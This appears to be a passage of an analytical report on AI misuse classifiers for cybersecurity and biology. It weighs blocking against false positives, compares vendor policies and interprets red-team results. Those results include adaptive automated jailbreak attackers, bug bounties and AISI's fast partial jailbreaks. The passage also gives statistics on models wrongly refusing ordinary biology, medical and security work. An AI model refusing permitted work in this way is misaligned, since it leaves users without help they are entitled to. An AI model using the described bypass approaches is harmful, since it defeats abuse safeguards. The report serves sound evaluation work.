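gain in blocking rate ÷ rise in false-positive rate > (C ÷ M) × (1 − b) ÷ b

At M = 10,000C, the right-hand side is almost 1. Moving from lenient to medium raises blocking by 15 percentage points and false positives by 0.45 points, a ratio of 33. Moving from medium to strict raises blocking by 4 points and false positives by 4.5, a ratio of 0.9, so the developer should stop at medium.

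A better classifier has a different trade-off curve. If retraining raised the blocking rate to 99% while the false-positive rate stayed at the medium setting's 0.5%, the total cost at M = 10,000C would fall from 55,000 to 15,000, far below the total for any threshold in the table.

Published results don't always show whether a developer has improved the trade-off or only moved along it. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model, tested without classifiers, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Stricter settings alone can't improve both measures. The model's biology refusals are harder to interpret. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of severe requests that Astra handled safely rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but the share of benign requests it didn't over-refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. With only one pair of results for each model, we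 can't tell whether OpenAI moved along the same trade-off curve or reached a better one and chose a stricter point on it.

### Problems with the cost calculation

The most obvious difficulty is that C and M are guesses. Nobody has a good estimate of the average harm from a missed exploit request, and a few disasters would probably account for most of it. A rough guess may still be enough to choose a setting, because the medium setting in the table causes the least total harm for any M between 300 and 11,250 times C. But if a developer estimated M at 10,000 times C, raising the estimate by just 13% would change the choice to the strict setting, which blocks ten times as many legitimate requests.

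The formula also treats each request separately, but an attack usually takes many requests. OpenAI assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns because an attacker can combine individually permissible steps from different sessions and accounts. Missing all of those steps may allow enormous harm, even if missing any one of them would cause very little.

Adding C and M obscures who is harmed. Wrongful blocks mostly affect security engineers and programmers whose work resembles theirs, while misses harm people such as hospital patients and bank customers, who may never have used the model. C and M can also overlap. If a classifier stops a defender from finding a flaw, the flaw stays open, and an attacker may find it with another tool. Some of the harm counted in M then belongs in C, which weakens the case for blocking.

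The hardest problem is that intent is often missing from the text. Suppose 100 people send the same request for an exploit, and one of them is a criminal. A classifier that reads only the request can at best assign p = 1% to each of them. If M is 10,000 times C, the rule blocks all 100, and retraining won't help because the requests are identical. Telling these people apart requires information about who they are, which is the reason for verified access.

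A developer can also train a model to give a partial answer instead of blocking the request. In its account of GPT-5, OpenAI argues that a yes-or-no choice about refusing works badly in dual-use fields, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. It trained the model to judge the safety of its own answer instead of the user's intent, and to be as helpful as the policy allows. A defender might then get an explanation of a flaw without a working exploit. This reduces both harmful answers and wrongful refusals, but a defender who needs the exploit to test a system still does not get it.

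### The argument over a wide margin

Anthropic's main argument for a wide margin is that it allowed an earlier general release. Since April 2026 the company had offered models of this class only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". At launch, the safeguards for all subjects combined, including biology, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, Anthropic says, users got effectively the same performance as from Mythos 5.

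The argument is good if the alternative was a delay. People who never do security work got a better model months sooner, and a security engineer whose requests fell back to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. But the argument weakens with time, because once Anthropic can build a more accurate classifier, it can narrow the margin without delaying a release. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, which implies it expected to loosen the safeguards. By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

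Axios reports that the interventions were a major complaint developers had about Anthropic. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told the outlet that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason. OpenAI has faced the same complaint. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help finding and patching a flaw and is refused as a suspected attacker. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said such refusals had forced it to use something else.

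These reports show that some customers were annoyed enough to look elsewhere, but not how many. They also raise a serious objection to blocking, which is that if defenders can switch to a less guarded model, attackers can too, and the block then inconveniences defenders without stopping attackers. The strength of this objection depends on what the other model can do. It is strong for debugging and routine flaw finding, where many models are good enough, but much weaker for the high-uplift work that only the most capable models can do. A policy that blocked little beyond that high-uplift work would answer most of the critics.

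### OpenAI's cyber policy

OpenAI draws similar lines in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), which divides the sensitive part of cybersecurity into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Its definitions depend more on scale and on the target. Anthropic lists scanning as low-risk if the systems are publicly accessible, whereas OpenAI counts large-scale scanning as high-risk. OpenAI treats chained exploitation of other people's systems, which combines several flaws into one attack, as a harmful action.

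In February OpenAI was also more willing to let people start work and check on them afterward. Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, under monitoring, but those who often used high-risk functions had to verify their identity to keep access. By September OpenAI had become stricter, restricting large-scale flaw hunting by agents and the development of chained exploits on GPT-6 Astra for users outside its trusted-user program. In a test of creating exploits to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with default access and 92% with vetted access. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the cost formula, a more capable model warrants a stricter policy.

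OpenAI did not use such a formula to set its published threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex. It required the first-stage topic classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity-related content. Sharma and colleagues had instead set a limit on false alarms. With either method, the developer chooses a point on the curve, which implies some ratio between C and M, but never has to state or defend that ratio.

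OpenAI says that it chose high recall at the expense of precision for GPT-5.3-Codex's second-stage monitor, and that its safeguards will sometimes block low-risk work as a result. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline cases and bypasses that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model responses that it should have flagged. Its precision was 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on responses, so about three in four of the responses it flagged were acceptable under the policy. These figures would differ on ordinary traffic, where easy cases are much more common.

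The OpenAI Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent or without proper authorization, but a monitor usually can't determine intent or authorization from a request alone. OpenAI partly compensates by using the account's history. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that rules out most dual-use work, and it applies this boundary to accounts it considers high-risk. In the formula, past behavior raises p, so the model can answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another.

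### A classifier with adjustable strictness

Companies that build on openly available models have to make these choices themselves, often with a ready-made classifier. The Qwen Team's classifier, Qwen3Guard, leaves part of the decision to the user. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that the classifier labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode it counts controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

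To find controversial examples, the researchers split their training data in half. They trained two models on each half, varying the mix of examples so that one leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe". They then ran both models on the other half and marked the texts on which the two disagreed as controversial. These are therefore cases where the label depends on how cautious the classifier is.

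Which mode scores better depends on the policy the test follows. The researchers compared the modes' F1 scores on public sets of prompts. On Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has a more permissive policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. A low score may therefore mean only that the classifier enforces a different policy from the one the test follows.

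Multilingual test results also conflict on whether strict or loose mode works better. On one multilingual set of prompts, the Qwen Team found that strict mode did far better than loose mode in every language reported. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, reports the opposite on a multilingual test chosen for that paper, where the same Qwen3Guard model averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode.

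Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas about where to stop harm. The Qwen Team suggests that some test makers let borderline prompts through because they trust the model to answer safely, while others want to block risky prompts before the model sees them. The first approach suits a service that also checks the model's answers, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do.

Qwen3Guard's two modes give a company only two points on the trade-off curve. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, criticizes this and the lack of separate settings for different kinds of harm. Qwen3Guard returns its verdict as words, without a score that a company could compare with C ÷ (C + M). Its categories are also too broad for a detailed cyber policy. One category covers hacking, theft and illegal drug production, so a company can't use the categories to block exploit writing while allowing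 a search for known flaws.

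## What a high blocking rate shows

A blocking rate such as 99% means little unless we know which requests the test contained, how hard the attacker tried and what counted as a success. Results for Claude Fable 5 vary widely for this reason. Its safeguards blocked every offensive task in one test, but an automated attacker got about one task in twenty past them in another. Red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, needed only a few hours to get answers to some harmful questions.

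### Plainly harmful requests

The easiest test for a classifier is a fixed set of undisguised harmful requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in such a test. According to Anthropic, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on the tasks. A classifier that failed this test would be useless, but passing it is no evidence that the classifier would block disguised requests.

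Even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier, the blocking rate depends on how the tester counts a block. In ExploitBench, a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%, after an average of 27 turns. A run can last 300 turns and counts as flagged whether the classifier reacts on turn 2 or turn 200. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much of the exploit the model had written before the flag. The runs also overlap heavily, because each flaw appears in ten of them.

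Anthropic tested the classifiers for Fable 5.1 on examples from every category of cyber activity that it means to block for general users. The classifiers reached the maximum score, so Anthropic calls the test saturated. Although a saturated test can no longer measure improvement, it can still detect a decline. If the next version scored 97%, Anthropic would know that retraining had made the classifiers worse at blocking these examples.

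The way a developer collects its examples can also make the classifier look better than it is. Anthropic built a separate test of requests to find software flaws by sampling real traffic from its monitoring probes and having a language model label it. A harmful request that the probes fail to detect is unlikely to enter such a sample, so missing it doesn't lower the classifier's score.

### Replays of known bypasses

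A somewhat harder test combines harmful requests with public jailbreak techniques. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 such techniques on the launch version of Fable 5. The model answered none of the partner's single-message requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defenses.

0DIN, a company that keeps a catalog of jailbreaks, found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop is encouraging, but 0DIN had less time to test Fable 5 because Anthropic suspended access to the model. 0DIN expects the Fable 5 count to rise with more testing.

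A high blocking rate on replays of old bypasses mainly shows that the developer has dealt with those bypasses, for example by training the classifier on variations of them. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a rate of "over 99%" for a retrained Fable 5 classifier, but this rate applies to a single known technique and is weak evidence about techniques that Anthropic hasn't seen.

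### Automated attackers that adapt

Real attackers change their approach when it fails. To imitate them, Anthropic built an automated red teamer from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. In each run, the attacker has up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short offensive task. When the safeguards block the attacker, it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure probably reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

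The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic reports 73% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5's safeguards cut the success rate to about a tenth of Opus 4.8's, which is much better evidence of robustness than the perfect score against undisguised requests.

A blocking rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per task or per call. If 1,000 runs each used all 400 turns, the attacker would make 400,000 calls and complete 54 tasks. A developer could report that as a blocking rate of 94.6% per task or more than 99.98% per call. The second figure sounds far safer, but an attacker cares about completing the task, and each call costs little.

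Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks are simple and unlike real cyberattacks. Some only involve encrypting files on a remote server. At launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex tasks in its production system. This suggests that the 5.4% figure overstates the danger. But the figure may also be too low, because Anthropic developed the automated red teamer while improving its classifiers and trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated red teamers. An unfamiliar attacker would probably succeed more often.

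Anthropic revised the test for Fable 5.1. The attacker still has 400 calls, and an automated check confirms whether it has achieved its goal. Anthropic removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven others, strengthened its checks for cheating and ran the test eight times per model. It also retested Fable 5 and found the two models about equally robust. That comparison is fair because both models were tested on the new tasks, but neither new result is comparable with the original 5.4%.

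An independent test covering many more kinds of harm was less favorable to Fable 5.1. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten areas, from hate speech to cybersecurity. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
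|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed changes to the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search, with feedback | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded against Fable 5 more than 100 times as often as the fixed attacks did. A tester who used only the fixed attacks could have reported a 99.96% blocking rate.

Fable 5.1's worse results don't necessarily mean its cyber classifiers were weaker, since both Fable models almost never helped with exploit development or ransomware. Fable 5.1 did worst on subjects outside the cyber and biology classifiers' scope, such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, where protection depends more on the main model's refusals. Anthropic's tests also suggest that these refusals had weakened. Without the extra safeguards or a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses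 to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

Attack success rates can also fall because a model answers fewer requests of any kind. Under adaptive search, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. When Franco counted only the prompts that each model had answered, the attacker succeeded about 10% of the time against both. Declining to answer is a good defense against a harmful request, but these results are hard to judge without a false-positive rate.

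Finally, the result depends on who judges which answers are harmful. Franco used five language models from different companies as judges and counted a success only if at least four agreed. The most lenient judge labeled 20.0% of the 6,840 disputed answers harmful, and the strictest labeled 66.5% harmful. With a single judge, the reported success rate could have varied more than threefold for the same answers.

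### Human red teams

People can try approaches that an automated attacker doesn't. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that organizes red teaming, ran a public and a private bug bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. By June 5, 2026, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private bounty succeeded.

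These numbers are less impressive than they look. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. Participants in both bounties had no access to the programming interface, so they couldn't automate their attacks extensively, and they couldn't return to an earlier point after a block. Attempts in the public bounty also averaged about 36 seconds each, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

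Professional testers had more success. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It spent roughly another five days using a published technique to look for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed.

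AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its red teamers had a jailbreak that obtained answers to single-message questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task as an agent, though they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The partner that replayed 30 public techniques had got no answers to harmful single-message requests. AISI's team probably did better because it could develop a new method instead of relying on old ones.

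Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's results roughly matched that expectation for long tasks but not for single questions. AISI warned against using its times to measure robustness, because its team had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks and was still testing when Fable 5 launched. Its figures of a few hours and about two days are therefore the time it took to make progress toward a universal jailbreak, not to find one.

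Outside testers found Fable 5.1 hard to break as well. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent it more than 6,500 requests. The testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks on individual tasks. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with its own automated attacker on tasks it had created independently, which avoids the problem of a developer testing against attacks it already knows. In 24 scenarios involving code with a known flaw, Fable 5.1 identified flaws and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, but it produced no working exploits. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5.1 permits identifying and demonstrating flaws, so these answers don't count as failures. A tester with a stricter policy would have scored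 them differently. In a second test, the attacker tried to get information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the cybersecurity and biology safeguards of Fable 5.2, released in November, as strong. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The drop in blocked requests is not evidence of robustness, because a looser threshold would also reduce blocks. To check whether the safeguards are equally strong, a tester would have to run the same adaptive attacks against both models.

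### What zero successes can rule out

A test that finds no successful attacks doesn't establish a success rate of zero. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately

p = 3 ÷ n

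Gray Swan's attacker failed on all 100 harmful queries, so by the statistical rule of three, the true success rate on queries of that kind could still be as high as about 3%. If the 30 public techniques that the partner tried were a random sample of all public techniques, up to about 10% of the rest could still work.

When a test finds a few successes, the true success rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. Gray Swan's two successes in 200 queries give a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. Combining the queries also hides a possible difference between the two groups. For the dual-use queries alone, the rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.2% to 7%.

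Large tests give much tighter limits only if the prompts are independent and resemble what real attackers would send. Under those conditions, 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts with no usable result would put its success rate below 0.05%, by the rule of three. If a tester sends thousands of variations on twenty ideas, the number of independent trials may be closer to twenty, which would raise the limit to about 15%.

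The same reasoning applies to hours of red teaming. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A hundred people could put in 333 hours in an afternoon, and a model released to the public may attract far more attackers than that.

Hours are also a poor measure of effort, because an expert with good tools may find in a day what hundreds of casual participants would miss. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in one version of Anthropic's 2026 Constitutional Classifiers after its bounty participants had failed to find any. A long unsuccessful search shows that a bypass is hard for those searchers to find with their tools, but it is much weaker evidence that no bypass exists.

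### Repeated attempts and account bans

An attacker usually needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

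If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it blocks 99.9%, reaching the same chance takes about 1,000 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the table can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 1% of methods always work and the other 99% never do. An attacker who picks one method at random and uses it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance. But an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it with others. Attackers also learn from failures, which raises their chances on later attempts.

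Franco found that adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rounds of refinement, and that further rounds added little. The successes would have been spread much more evenly if every round had the same independent chance of success. Apparently some requests were easy to get through, while others failed in every variation the attacker tried. An attacker may therefore gain less from persisting with the same tool than the table suggests, and much more from using a better one.

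Account bans change the calculation because they limit how often an attacker can try. Let q be the chance that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p at 1% and q at 10%, this is about 9%, however many attempts the attacker plans to make. The attacker would need about ten accounts to get back to a 63% chance. Bans are therefore most useful when new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity, and they do little against someone who can open accounts freely.

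Account bans can also punish legitimate users. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of a security engineer's requests and each block carries a 10% chance of a ban. The engineer would have a 63% chance of losing the account within 200 requests. A company whose classifier wrongly blocks many requests therefore can't safely ban people for a single flag and has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

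Anthropic retains all traffic to Fable 5 and comparable models for 30 days, partly to detect such patterns. It considers a complete defense against universal jailbreaks probably impossible, and says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Etay Maor, an executive at the security company Cato Networks, described safeguards to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades" and doubted that they would stop the most determined attackers. On both accounts, safeguards delay attackers. Whether the delay is useful depends on how quickly the company notices an attack, which a blocking rate doesn't measure. Most tests leave this out. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, can keep going after many blocks, whereas a real attacker might have lost the account by then.

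### How much a success matters

An attack success rate counts every success equally, even though some give an attacker almost nothing. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged that one contained only permitted work. Six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained an exploit only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

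Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1, but it has not measured this. If so, these four successes add little to what an attacker can already do. Giving the weaker model the same tasks on its own, with equally skilled testers and the same amount of time, would show how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

Developers and outside researchers can disagree about whether a jailbreak happened. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs came from another source and the rest contained general information that was already public. Fallback to an older model can make confusion about the source more likely. Anthropic also argued that getting past the main model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers. These objections are reasonable, but the company was judging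 an attack on its own product, and an independent panel would be more convincing.

A universal jailbreak is far more serious than a task-specific one. If participants in the public bounty had found one universal jailbreak instead of their two task-specific ones, the success rate would have been half as high, but the result would have been much worse. Anthropic tries to capture this difference with its severity scale for jailbreaks, and says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

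## Counting wrongful blocks and who suffers them

A classifier that blocked every request would pass every robustness test, so a blocking rate means little without a count of wrongful blocks. Wrongful blocks are harder to count than blocked attacks. Red teamers know which of their requests are attacks because they wrote them, but a developer reviewing a blocked request from a real user often can't tell what the user wanted.

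Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5 was under 5% of sessions, while outside testers published figures from 2% to more than 99%. All may be accurate, because the testers counted different things and used very different mixes of requests.

### Four ways of counting

The most direct method is to count blocks on live traffic. The developer has a record of every block, and the requests come from people doing real work. But the count includes correct blocks as well as wrongful ones, and the developer has to work out which are which. Because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones, most of the blocks may be mistakes.

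Live traffic also leaves out users who have stopped sending requests. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell, a senior director at the security company Suzu Labs, says that newer models' guardrails increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code, so Krell still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work. Those requests never reach the newer models' classifiers and don't add to the count of blocks. The same is true of a biologist who gave up on Fable 5 in its first week.

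A second method is to have another model grade the traffic. To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic then compared how often different models' classifiers blocked those sessions. Using traffic from older models makes sense because it can include people who had given up on Fable 5. The sample would still miss Krell, who uses a model older than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

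The grader also makes mistakes, which can greatly distort the measured rate of wrongful blocks when the true rate is low. Suppose a sample contains 9,000 defensive sessions and 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the defensive ones, or 90. If the grader mislabels 50 harmful sessions as defensive and the classifier correctly blocks all 50, the developer will count 140 wrongful blocks in 9,050 sessions, a rate of about 1.5% instead of 1%. The opposite error, labeling a defender's session harmful, would hide wrongful blocks. A grader that follows the developer's policy may make this error because it may misclassify the same requests that the classifier does.

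The third method uses a set of questions known to be harmless, so the tester doesn't have to guess at intent afterward. Anyone with access to the model can do this. But the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks, and test questions are usually tidier than real work. For example, a multiple-choice question about network security is much tidier than a log full of an intruder's commands.

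User reports are the fourth source. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collected complaints from the days after launch. One user couldn't get help with a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions went to the weaker Opus 4.8.

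Reports like these are good for finding kinds of mistakes the developer didn't think to test for. They can't provide a rate, because few people post about requests that went through, and the silliest failures probably spread furthest. Users also have to notice a problem before they can report it. At launch, for example, Fable 5 had a separate safeguard that, without telling the user, made it less useful for developing rival AI models, as Willison (2026) highlighted. Anthropic made these interventions visible within days, after many users objected.

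### Disagreement over what is harmless

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which requests are harmless, and experts often disagree. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, had three security researchers rate 430 requests for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a software flaw is real. The researchers rated how far a correct answer would take someone toward a working attack, on a four-point scale from only showing that the flaw exists to being an attack itself.

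Two raters gave the same score in only 52.5% of comparisons. Even on a scale reduced to "safe" and "risky", they disagreed in almost 18% of comparisons. If a classifier followed one expert's judgment perfectly, another expert would still find many of its decisions wrong. Proofs of concept are among the most disputed requests in the field, so experts would presumably agree much more often about ordinary debugging.

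Some of the disagreement is about which blocks should count as wrongful. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that bans on broad topics restrict defenders too much. They propose judging a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the work is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it. Under the last criterion, two requests that are equally useful to an attacker could be treated differently because defenders make one of them every day. A false-positive rate would reflect that difference only after the classifier had blocked requests.

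A tester's idea of a wrongful block can also differ from the developer's. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. A student who asked about cell division and got the weaker model would reasonably call that a mistake, but the system was working roughly as planned.

Testers don't agree on what counts as a refusal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran security agents on two benchmarks and used a different rule for each. On one, a refusal counted only if the attempt also failed, while on the other it counted even if the agent later got the right answer. Both rules are defensible, since the first measures lost work and the second measures interruptions, but the two rates aren't comparable.

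### Requests, sessions and users

The same classifier can have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 5% or 63%, depending on the denominator. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, and each request has the same independent chance of a block. The chance of at least one block in a session of 50 requests is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Someone who has 20 such sessions in a month makes 1,000 requests, and the chance of at least one block is

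1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer could truthfully report that 99.9% of requests go through even if most of its regular users run into a wrongful block every month. Which figure matters depends on how much a block disrupts the user's work. The rate per request is a fair measure if the user only has to resend a question, but if a block ruins an hour of automated work, the rate per session is closer to what the user experiences.

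Real blocks are not independent. They cluster in particular conversations and among particular users, which lowers the share of sessions affected but makes those sessions much worse. Suppose 2% of users do security work and the classifier blocks something in 60% of their sessions, compared with 0.5% of everyone else's. If everyone has the same number of sessions, the average is

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1.7%

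The average is only 1.7%, but the security users account for about 71% of the affected sessions, and wrongful blocks interrupt most of what they do with the model.

The average can also improve because wrongly blocked users leave. If half of the security users in this example leave, the share of affected sessions falls from 1.7% to 1.1%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A developer that watched only the average might conclude that its safeguards had become less intrusive. Reporting separate rates for security, biology and general users would help, as would tracking how many people in each group leave.

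### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's launch figure came from early data and counts both correct and wrongful blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block must have been lower. If a typical session had 50 requests and the blocks were evenly spread, blocks in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.1% of requests were blocked. With ten requests per session, it would be about 0.5%.

The rate for any one profession could be very different from this average. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the average would still be under 5% as long as the classifiers interrupted no more than 2% of other sessions. Anthropic's statement would then be true, but biologists could use Fable 5 only as a way to reach Opus 4.8.

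Outside tests suggest that something like this happened. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions, but on only 2% of tasks in its separate test of professional work. It tested the same model both times, so the difference probably comes from the mix of tasks.

Vals AI, another testing company, had more trouble with refusals. Its *Claude Fable 5* describes a high rate, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the rate in those subjects at nearly 100%. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The score on its overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set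 of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop that large means Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the science questions.

The same article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long pieces of work. Long tasks, like long sessions, give a classifier many chances to trigger. They also make a wrongful block more disruptive, because a different model may have to take over halfway through.

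An anonymous web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a small, informal test. Using Anthropic's coding tool, the tester asked Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from a standard academic exam set. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
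| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The overall rate of 36% reflects the tester's choice of subjects more than the classifier's behavior. With 120 biology questions, the tester might have reported 100%, and with 120 mathematics questions, close to 0%. The results for individual subjects are more useful. The safeguards blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes, and they blocked school biology more often than virology, so they can't have been measuring danger very well. They look more like a filter for biology in general, which fits Anthropic's stated plan for the launch.

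Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, so finding no blocks in computer security is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 18%. Even so, the result is far from the near-total refusals that Vals AI saw in cybersecurity. The difference may be because exam questions test concepts, whereas other benchmarks include practical tasks that look more like an attack.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson et al., 2026) reports a much larger test on eight medical benchmarks. Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions on six of them, while two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none on most of the benchmarks. The highest rate came from a test of diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms, in which Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. It still refused 91% of these cases when they were retried without the wording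 about clinical decision support.

Difficulty doesn't explain the refusals. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the other three models all got 215 of those right. The refusals fell mostly on basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology, and less on decisions about patients. Fable 5 scored 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 96.6% on the questions it answered. The first score alone would have made it look worse at medicine than its predecessors.

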